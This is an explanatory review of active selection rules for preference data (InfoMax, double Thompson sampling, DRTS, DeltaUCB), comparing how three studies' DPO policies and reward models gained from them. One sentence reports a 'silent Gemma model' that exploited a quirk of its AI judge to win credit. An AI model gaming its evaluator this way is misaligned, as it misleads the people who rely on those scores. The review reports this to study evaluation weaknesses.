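| **A** | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| **B** | 2.5 | 2 to 3 |
| **C** | 0 | −2 to 2 |
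| **D** | −0.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 |
| **E** | −3 | −3.5 to −2.5 |

InfoMax picks the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain. It picks C and D because the probability that C beats D could be between 3% and 99%.

Double Thompson sampling, the rule that worked well for Dwaracherla and colleagues, selects two responses that might each be the best. Here it always selects A and B.

Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random value from each response's range and picks the response with the highest value, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. It pairs E with A most of the time and with B otherwise. Because the draws are random, a response with a wide range occasionally gets the highest or lowest value, so the method still explores.

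For every pair, DeltaUCB subtracts the bottom of one response's range from the top of the other's. It then picks the pair with the largest difference, without any random draws. In the example, that pair is A and E, with a difference of 3.5 − (−3.5) = 7. A response with an uncertain score is more likely to be picked, but only if it could plausibly be much better or much worse than another.

Both new rules build on delta learning, the idea behind Olmo 3's preference pairs. Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each resulting dataset and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and scored it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Before training, the four-benchmark average was 0.506 and the RewardBench 2 score was 0.290. They treat a difference of at least 0.008 in the average or 0.02 in the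 RewardBench 2 score as significant.

| Rule | Judge's average score, preferred response | Judge's average score, rejected response | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| **InfoMax** | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| **Double Thompson sampling** | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| **DRTS** | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| **DeltaUCB** | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
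| **Large Qwen model against small one** | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB improved policy performance more than twice as much as random choice did. InfoMax improved it significantly less. For reward models, InfoMax beat random choice by 0.019, just under the threshold.

When the researchers repeated the experiment, the gains in policy performance held up better than the reward-model gains. Over five runs, DRTS averaged +0.114 for the policy and DeltaUCB +0.101, far above the single random run. Their reward-model gains fell to +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as random choice. One likely reason is that the researchers had tuned the active rules but not random choice, which has no settings to tune. They had tried up to twelve combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one that did best on these benchmarks, which favours lucky runs.

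Active selection saved more labels for policies than for reward models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random ones, a saving of at least five-sixths. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third.

The heads also benefited from being built on a frozen reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which had already been trained on millions of preference pairs. The same number of new labels might produce much poorer estimates in a language or specialist field that existing reward models judge badly.

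### Informative pairs and trainable pairs

A label can improve the reward model's predictions of what raters prefer, and it can give the policy an example to learn from. InfoMax's pairs suit the first purpose. Melikidze and colleagues found that it picked answers from small, older models unusually often, because those answers were erratic and hard to predict. DPO then made the policy more likely to write the better of two mediocre responses. The preferred response in an InfoMax pair averaged 3.67 out of 5, compared with 4.52 in a random pair.

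Double Thompson sampling finds two excellent responses for each pair, so the preferred one averages only 0.27 points more than the other, and the policy learns little from the contrast. This didn't matter in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, where the policy never learned from the pairs.

In DPO, the pair that people label is also the pair that trains the policy. Asghari and colleagues separate the two. Their rater labels the pair with the highest variance, which trains the reward model, while the policy learns mostly from pairs of the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. DRTS and DeltaUCB select similar pairs, so the two papers conflict less than their results for uncertainty-based rules suggest. Uncertain pairs can be worth labelling if a reward model trained on them is used to form better training pairs.

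The mismatch may be largely specific to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two other ways of training directly on pairs. Random choice improved a great deal, to +0.123 with IPO and +0.166 with SimPO. DRTS still led with +0.158 and +0.181, but DeltaUCB, at +0.126 and +0.175, was no longer clearly ahead. DRTS and DeltaUCB reached their best performance with far fewer pairs than random choice, so they may still save labels when the budget is small. When InfoMax was used with IPO, the policy's accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 76% to almost zero.

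### Why the results differ

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of responses** | Current policy, sixteen per prompt | Current policy | 30 other models |
| **Selection rule** | Highest variance across 100 reward estimates | Unpredictable prompts, then large implicit-reward gaps | Large plausible difference in quality (DRTS, DeltaUCB) |
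| **Training method** | Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model | Online DPO | DPO on the finished dataset |
| **Baseline for the main result** | Random pairs from the starting model | Random pairs from the current policy | Random pairs from the same 30 models |
| **Labeller** | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Several reward models and GPT-5 models | Qwen 3 as AI judge |
| **Main result** | More than tenfold saving, including online updating | No consistent gain | At least sixfold saving for DPO, much less for reward models |

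Oh and colleagues think random choice did well because the current policy's responses already make informative pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also took their candidates from the current policy, and selecting among them still beat random choice. Model size is also unlikely to explain the different results, since the largest models had 7 billion parameters in one study and 9 billion in the other.

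The training method is a more likely explanation. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a separate reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online method. A reward model can apply what it learns from one label to many unlabelled responses. In online DPO, a label trains the policy only on the pair it belongs to, so a well-chosen query has less effect.

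The selection rule also matters. Oh and colleagues' rule and DeltaUCB both prefer pairs of responses with large gaps, but they measure the gap differently. DeltaUCB uses a separate model's estimate of the difference in quality, whether or not the policy has learned that difference. Oh and colleagues' rule uses the implicit-reward gap, which measures how strongly the policy already favours one response, so a label that agrees with the policy changes it little. The policy may therefore have moved less from its starting point, which could explain why active selection often gave lower win rates and, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, slightly better benchmark scores.

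DRTS also depended on having weak models in the pool. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted it to the 15 largest models, its gain fell to +0.017, less than random choice gained with all 30. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was +0.090. A collector who samples from only one good policy may get no response bad enough to provide the contrast, so the sixfold saving may not carry over to on-policy collection.

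### Labels that came from models

The three simulated raters leave out different features of human judgement. Asghari and colleagues' simulator includes random error but bases every choice on the same underlying scores, whereas real raters have different tastes and some are careless. The Qwen judge behind *ActiveUltraFeedback* compares precise average scores, so it picks a definite winner even between two nearly identical responses. In the researchers' own check, the judge agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time.

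The first two studies also use the same judge for labels and evaluation, which is a weakness because a policy that learns a quirk of the judge gets credit for it, as the silent Gemma model did. Asghari and colleagues' rater is far larger than their policy, which should make the rater harder to exploit, but they report win rates from that rater alone. Melikidze and colleagues tested their policies on separate benchmarks, three of which measure maths, instruction-following and factual accuracy, so their gains are less likely to come only from exploiting the judge's quirks.

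Human raters could make the savings larger or smaller. People would find most DRTS pairs easy, since one response is usually good and the other bad, so they might answer faster and disagree less than on random pairs. But easy pairs are also where human judgement is least needed. The Qwen pairs in the table required no judgements, yet they gave the largest policy gain under DPO. Anyone using DRTS to save human labels for DPO should therefore compare it with using no human labels, at least on common tasks where a larger model can be trusted to write the better answer. The Qwen pairs did badly with the reward model, IPO and SimPO, so judgements are still useful there.
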